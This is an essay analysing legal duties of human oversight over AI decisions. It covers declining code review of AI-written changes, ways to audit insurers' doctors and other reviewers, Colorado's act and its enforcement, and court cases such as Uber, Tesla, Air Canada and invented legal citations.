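In software companies, one developer usually reviews another's proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before it takes effect. AI now writes many of these changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer. The company had almost exactly met it by April 2026, but review had changed considerably.

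| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the end, the company was making 3.1 times as many changes as at the start, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment.

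Developers nevertheless didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that counting reversions misses defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

A reversion happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo all of that change. Suppose an AI-written change makes a hospital's dose checker round some children's doses incorrectly. If a developer notices and corrects the rounding in a new change, the company records a bug fix but no reversion. If nobody notices, it records neither. The same is true of a security flaw that goes unnoticed until attackers find it two years later. With fewer people reading the code, there are fewer chances to notice such problems.

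He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The data don't show whether developers finally had time to fix old bugs or AI introduced new ones. But developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge in new bugs.

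The flat reversion rate could also mean that the missing human reviews never caught much, or that the automated reviewers caught the same problems. The study can't test either explanation, because the whole company got automated review at about the same time. It also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on the tools.

Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Code changes with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review than others. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line on AI-assisted changes than in early 2024, before AI agents came into use, and 54% fewer on other changes. Reviewers therefore seem to have had less attention for all code.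 However, comments per line are a crude measure, since long and repetitive code may need fewer of them.

None of these companies was following a legal oversight duty. But if a statute required "human review" of each change, developers under the same pressure could comply by approving changes without comment, much like the insurer's doctors who had one minute per file.

### Whether an oversight law has ever worked

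No published study appears to have measured whether a human oversight duty reduces errors or harm, mainly because many of the most detailed duties are recent or not yet in effect. The studies of New York City's hiring law counted published documents, which is little evidence of whether anyone got a fairer decision.

Kentucky's bail reform is the closest to a real-world test of an oversight duty, since researchers could compare decisions before and after a law that governed how judges used an algorithm. But the law required judges to consider the algorithm and explain their departures from it, whereas an oversight duty requires reviewers to check the algorithm and may also require them to explain why they agreed with it. The reform shows that legal instructions can change how decision-makers act, and that the change may be uneven and fade within a few years. It doesn't show that a duty to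 supervise would prevent mistakes.

Health insurance is probably the best place for a proper study of whether oversight duties work. States are adopting rules on AI denials at different times, insurers make enough decisions for statistical analysis, and doctors can re-examine the files. California would be a poor choice because it already required clinicians to make denials before its AI law. Georgia might be better if its new requirement, which takes effect in January 2027, changes who decides.

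Researchers would take random samples of denials from before and after the law, in Georgia and in a similar state without such a rule. Independent doctors would judge each denial without knowing where or when it was made. The estimated effect of the law would be

(G₁ − G₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where G is the share of denials that were wrong in Georgia, C is the share in the comparison state, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. If wrong denials fell from 10% to 7% in Georgia and from 10% to 9% in the other state, the law's estimated effect would be a fall of 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes improvements that would have happened anyway, such as better software, provided that they affected both states equally.

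To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the researchers would need about 6,400 denials in each of the four groups. Paying doctors $34 for each careful twelve-minute review would cost nearly $900,000. The study would actually need more denials, and so cost more, because files from the same insurer tend to contain similar mistakes. That is a lot for a university to spend, but much less than the cost of imposing an ineffective rule on every insurer in a state.

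The study would also have to sample approvals and measure delays, since an insurer could reduce wrong denials by approving nearly everything. It would need records of which files involved AI and how long reviewers spent on them. Without those records, a disappointing result could mean either that human review doesn't work or that insurers never really did it. National insurers might also adopt Georgia's procedure in every state. The comparison state would then improve too, making a successful law look useless.

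A regulator could avoid some of these problems by randomising its inspections. An insurance commissioner could randomly choose half of the state's insurers, inspect how their doctors review AI recommendations, and compare wrong denials between the two halves a year later. This would test enforcement of the duty, not the duty itself. A state may have too few insurers for a precise answer, but the method would work well for employers under Colorado's act, because there are thousands of them.

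## How oversight duties are proved and enforced

If an inspector finds that an insurer's doctors approve denials without reading them, the inspector needs a law that lets somebody enforce the duty and evidence that a court will accept. The main oversight laws and bills differ as much in who can enforce them as in what they require.

### Who can act, and what it costs the company

| Law or bill | Who may act | Penalty | Chance to fix the problem first | Lawsuits by people affected |
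|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (oversight duties apply from December 2027) | National market surveillance authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No general right, though authorities can order corrections | People can complain to the authority but need another law to claim compensation |
| GDPR | Data protection authorities and courts | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | No right, though authorities can begin with a reprimand or an order | Yes, including for compensation |
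| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Attorney general only | Up to $20,000 per violation | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | No new right to sue |
| Missouri HB 1746, original text (failed) | Injured people, through the courts | Compensation, no fine | None | Yes |
| Missouri SB 1012, as the Senate passed it (failed) | Licensing boards, for professionals | Professional discipline | None | No new right under its AI responsibility section |
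| Ohio HB 469 (pending) | Injured people, through the courts | Compensation, no fine | None | Yes |

In Colorado, a violation is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, with a separate violation for each affected consumer. If the employer in Denver denied all 201 rejected applicants their rights, the theoretical maximum penalty would be about $4 million.

The employer would probably pay much less. Under Colorado's act, as written, the attorney general must first send a notice if a cure seems possible, and can sue only if the employer hasn't fixed the violation within sixty days. An employer could therefore wait for a notice before training a reviewer. The attorney general can skip the cure period by proving that the employer waited deliberately or had broken the act repeatedly. The attorney general can also decide that no cure is possible, which seems right when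 someone else already has the job.

From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many companies received a cure period, how many failed to use it, and how many cases the state filed. These will be some of the first regular figures on how a state enforces a right to human review.

Maximum fines in Europe are much higher, but the fines imposed for automated decisions have been modest. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it rejected credit card applications automatically and then failed to give customers a proper explanation.

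The Missouri and Ohio bills relied mainly on lawsuits. Strohacker lists no enforcing agency or fine in the Ohio bill. According to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research, Missouri's Senate bill would have let people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, if a companion chatbot harmed them through a violation. But the bill would have given the family with the flooded apartment no new claim.

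Missouri's attorney general expected to cover any litigation costs from HB 1749, a bill similar to SB 1012, with existing resources, but reserved the right to ask for more money if the work grew. Legislative staff applied that estimate to SB 1012 and assumed that current employees could handle the work. That may have been realistic, since SB 1012 gave the attorney general little to enforce.

### Evidence that somebody reviewed the case

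Poor oversight is easier to prove than good oversight. If a regulator asks the insurer to show that its doctors really review the software's denials, the insurer will probably start with job descriptions that give each doctor the authority to overrule the software. The regulator should read them, because a doctor without that authority can't comply. But job descriptions are easy to write, so the regulator should also ask for cases in which a doctor overruled the software, and find out whether the decision stood and whether it reduced the doctor's bonus.

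Staffing records are harder to fake. If an insurer makes 500,000 decisions a year and pays for 6,800 hours of doctors' reviewing time, the average review can't last longer than 49 seconds. The regulator can calculate this from those two numbers without seeing the software.

Time logs can expose individual cases. A doctor who reads 250 words a minute needs twelve minutes for a 3,000-word medical file. If the log shows that the doctor closed it after 40 seconds, the doctor can't have read more than about 170 words. A log entry of twelve minutes proves much less, because the doctor may have left the file open while making coffee. Short times are therefore strong evidence of a bad review, and long times are weak evidence of a good one. (A short review can still be adequate if one missing document settles the case.)

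Other logs can show which version of the software ran, what it recommended, which documents the reviewer opened and what reason the reviewer gave. Colorado's act requires companies to keep for three years the records needed to demonstrate compliance. The act's examples of these records are version numbers, lists of software changes and records of fixes. They help reconstruct what the software did but reveal little about the reviewer. The August draft rules filled this gap by requiring a record of each review.

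Many companies will want to cite their override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. It proves surprisingly little. The claims reviewers who corrected 200 of the software's 500 errors and made 190 false overrides in 10,000 decisions had an override rate of 3.9%, but very different reviewers could produce the same figure:

| Reviewers, all overriding 3.9% of 10,000 recommendations | Correct overrides | False overrides | Wrong decisions left |
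|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 390 | 0 | 110 |
| The reviewers above | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Choosing files at random | about 20 | about 370 | about 850 |

The random reviewers leave the insurer with far more wrong decisions than the 500 it started with. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would make this worse, since reviewers could meet it most easily by rejecting a few recommendations a day without reading them. An override rate of zero over thousands of decisions is a better warning sign, unless the software is nearly perfect.

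To find out which row describes the insurer, somebody has to know which recommendations were right. Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of files, or the regulator could plant recommendations it knows are wrong. Suppose it plants 60 and the insurer's doctors catch 18. If they normally caught at least half of such errors, the chance of catching so few through bad luck would be well under 1%.

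A small company can't judge a reviewer reliably from a handful of planted errors. If there are only five, a reviewer who normally catches 80% would miss two or more about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who normally catches 40% would catch at least four about 9% of the time, and might look excellent. Small companies could pool their results with others that use the same software, although this would hide an unusually careless office. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because absurd recommendations would make any reviewer look good.

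The cheapest sensible order is to check staffing first, then time logs, and then to plant errors where the first two leave doubt.

Regulators can also make companies state publicly what their reviewers do. California's rules require employers to describe the human's role before they use a covered system (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*). The Colorado Attorney General's August draft (2026) required a similar description after an adverse decision. One of its sample letters tells a scholarship applicant that "a human reviewer verified the outcome". That statement is misleading if the reviewer spent two seconds on the application, and a state may find it easier to prove that a statement was misleading than that a review was inadequate.

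### What courts have done

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, and argued in court that employees in its risk team had investigated each case. A lower court accepted this account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had made its decisions remotely, without hearing the drivers, and hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. The appeal court described the human involvement as not much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

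The drivers won the right to an explanation of the decisions. In October 2023 another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully. The appeal ruling is important because Uber had to prove that the review was real. Uber can produce its employees' training records much more easily than a driver in London can prove that those employees had no training.

American patients have made similar complaints about insurers, but under different laws. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months using a program called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program only matches treatments to diagnosis codes, isn't AI, and is used after patients have received care. Patients sued, arguing among other things that their plans promised a medical director's decision. In March 2025 a federal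 judge in California let part of the case continue.

A suit against UnitedHealth in Minnesota is closer to the stroke patient's case. The families of older patients claim that the company used a program called nH Predict to end payment for rehabilitation against their doctors' advice. They allege that 90% of its denials were wrong, but that figure is based on appealed denials, which are a poor guide to denials as a whole. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families argue that the company broke its contract. UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

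Neither ruling decided what the doctors did. But both suggest that an insurer can create an enforceable duty of human review by promising one, even where no oversight statute applies. An insurer could respond by removing the promise from its documents, unless the law requires the promise.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide the blame between a human supervisor and the product's maker. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot when he or she dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, and Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible.

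In August 2025 the jury set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it, about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still punished the company for how it designed and described a system that depended on the driver's attention. This partly answers Elish's worry that the operator absorbs all the blame. But other juries may decide differently, and few injured people can afford to take a carmaker to trial.

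*Moffatt v. Air Canada* involved much less money. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

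The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it used ordinary negligence law to reach the result the Missouri bills' clause on blaming the AI was meant to secure. That supports the argument that such a clause adds little.

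### Lawyers who don't check their citations

Of the duties to check AI outputs, courts most often enforce one that lawyers owed long before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer who signs a document to make a reasonable inquiry into whether its legal arguments have support. A lawyer who submits a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented has usually failed to make that inquiry.

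In the first well-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 on two lawyers and their firm. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, now keeps a worldwide database of decisions about invented citations and similar errors. It listed about 500 in early November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, an increase of four to five a day. Many of the entries concern people who represented themselves, and some judges only gave a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers.

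Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from submitting invented citations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over such citations, reasoning that there would be fewer such incidents if fines and embarrassment worked. The judge was probably right that a small fine is a weak deterrent for a large firm.

But a rising count doesn't prove that sanctions have no effect, because many more people now use AI to write legal documents and judges know to look for mistakes. Suppose 2% of 10,000 AI-assisted briefs contain invented cases one year, and 1% of 60,000 do the next. The number of bad briefs triples from 200 to 600 even though the error rate halves. Nobody has the figures to rule this out. A court system could get them by checking the citations in a random sample of briefs every year, which software could largely do. It could then compare courts that impose heavy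 sanctions with courts that only warn.

Courts can enforce this duty frequently because violations are easy to prove. A brief is usually public, a named lawyer signs it, and an opponent with a reason to find mistakes can look up a citation in about a minute. If the cited case doesn't exist, the judge can find a violation without knowing how long the lawyer spent on the brief or how the chatbot works. An insurer's denial has few of these features, since the patient rarely sees the whole file and a wrong judgment about medical necessity may not be obvious.

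Legislators could copy some of them, for example by requiring that a named reviewer sign each denial and that the patient's doctor receive the documents the reviewer used. The lawyers' record is still discouraging, because hundreds of them skipped a check that takes a minute despite having training, a clear duty and a licence to lose. The database can't show how many others did the check properly.

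### Secrecy

People who challenge an AI decision often need information that only the company holds. In the Tesla case, the victims' lawyers struggled for years to get data from the crash. Tesla said it could not find some of it, but an expert working for the victims eventually recovered it from the car's computer. Most people who lose a job or an insurance claim can't hire such an expert.

Colorado's August draft dealt with some of this. A software developer could withhold required information only if it was a trade secret or protected by law, and then had to cite the legal authority and meet its disclosure duty in another way. An employer that couldn't explain how the software influenced a decision would violate the act, so it couldn't defend itself by arguing that nobody understands the software.

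Businesses objected to the October version. Crenshaw argued that giving people their scores could help competitors and fraudsters work out how a scoring model operates. That risk is real for fraud-detection software, because thousands of people could pool their scores, but the warehouse applicant can't reconstruct a hiring model from a single score of 38. Another rule gave companies fifteen days to list every third party that held relevant data the company didn't have. Crenshaw's objection to this rule was stronger, because complying could be very hard for an employer with several suppliers.

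The EU Court of Justice reached a reasonable compromise in its February 2025 ruling on explanations. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Settlements can hide evidence too. Missouri's Senate bill would have banned non-disclosure terms in settlements while letting courts protect certain personal information, according to the legislature's summary. Under that rule, if the property manager had paid one flooded family to settle, the next family could have found out. But without confidentiality, some defendants would offer less or refuse to settle.

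### Causation when reviewers miss most errors

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove causation, and the evidence on human reviewers makes this harder.

Suppose software wrongly denies care to 100 patients and the insurer's doctors don't look at any of the files. If careful doctors would have caught 40% of the errors, proper review would have helped 40 of the patients. But each patient has to show that review would more likely than not have helped them, and 40% is less than half. All 100 could lose, except any whose file makes the mistake unusually obvious. If careful doctors would have caught 60%, all 100 could win, including the 40 whom review would not have helped.

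This lets an insurer that skips human review defend itself, perversely, by citing research showing how poorly human reviewers perform. Some American states, including Missouri, have a partial solution for medical malpractice, called loss of chance. Their courts can compensate a patient for losing, for example, a 40% chance of a better outcome. Extending that rule to oversight duties would make the insurer pay for roughly the harm its failure caused.

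From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that cover software. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The rules would help the triage patient with the heart attack if the hospital's software reached the market after that date. They wouldn't help the warehouse applicant, because they don't cover purely financial losses.

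### Contracts between companies

An AI company's contract can require its customer to cover any damages the company has to pay for the AI's mistakes. Colorado's act voids such a term if it would protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Other commercial terms generally remain valid, and companies may insure themselves. If the hiring software misreads everyone's dates equally badly, the mistake probably isn't discrimination, so the act wouldn't void a term that made the employer cover the vendor's damages.

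In a discrimination case, the act divides liability according to fault. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. This gives both companies a reason to be careful. But if the vendor has gone bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000, unless existing law makes the employer liable for the rest. A vendor is also not liable under this section for uses it didn't intend, advertise or agree to, so it has an incentive to define the intended uses narrowly in its contracts.

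Responsibility is still hard to assign in more complicated arrangements. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the Colorado department asked for comments on how to divide responsibility between a company and a vendor that runs the software on its behalf. The department's August draft also created a category for companies that build someone else's system into their own product and sell it on. These companies would have to obtain the original developer's documents and make them available to their customers. Without such a rule, an employer's reviewer might never learn about a known weakness in a component whose developer doesn't deal directly with the employer.

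### Small budgets

Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about 830 hours of work a year, enough for eight investigations if each takes 100 hours.

Suppose the act covers 5,000 companies and the state picks eight at random to investigate each year. Each company then has a one-in-625 chance of being investigated, so even a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $1,600 a year. A company could easily save more than that by not training reviewers. The deterrent should be somewhat stronger in practice, because the department already has other consumer protection staff and would choose its targets from complaints. But New York City's experience with its hiring law showed that people seldom complain about software they don't know about.

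The department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but Crenshaw fairly objected that the statement doesn't define the phrase or bind anyone. Attorney General Phil Weiser's second term ends in January 2027, so a successor will decide whether to keep the policy. Crenshaw asked for at least a year's delay, a grace period or staged deadlines. Staged deadlines could make sense, and record-keeping should probably come first, because the state can't judge the reviews later without records of them.

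### The federal challenge to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process to discourage and challenge state AI laws. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes Colorado as the first apparent target.

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's earlier AI act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It argued that the act forced developers to promote Colorado's views on controversial subjects such as racial justice.

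The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department alleged that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

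Three days later, a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to pause enforcement. The order bars Colorado from starting an investigation or other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, including the new act. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe the pause as covering xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to one company.

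Violations during this period are protected from penalties, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explained, so the order does more than delay enforcement. Suppose the judge rules on 1 March 2027, which means the protected period runs until 15 March, and the warehouse applicant's employer fails to send the required disclosure by 12 March. The state couldn't pursue the missed deadline, but it could still argue that the employer's continuing silence after 15 March was a new violation.

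The case was still open in mid-November 2026. The company must request its injunction within 28 days after the state's final adoption of its rules. That deadline is 17 December if the 28 days run from 19 November, when the attorney general adopted the rules, but later if they run from the date the rules become final.

It isn't clear how much of the lawsuit still applies. The equal protection claim mainly targeted the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature has removed. A requirement that a trained person reread a CV doesn't obviously favour any group. A free speech argument against compulsory disclosures might still work against the new act, and the order allows xAI to amend its complaint. Federal officials have continued to attack the old law. In July, two months after Colorado repealed it, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026)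 reported that a federal proposal specifically mentioned the law.

A similar case in Minnesota went differently because the state didn't agree to a freeze. In July xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, five days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department filed in support of the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge didn't decide whether the law was likely to be constitutional, so the ruling offers little guidance on Colorado's act.

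The Justice Department also enforces laws against AI misuse. In November it created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But federal cases wouldn't replace a state-law right to human review, because no general federal law gives job applicants that right.

States can still use their older consumer protection laws, which are harder to attack as AI regulation because they don't mention AI. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes coordinated lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. An attorney general could bring the same kind of case against an insurer that promised its customers a doctor's review if that review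 lasted only 1.2 seconds.
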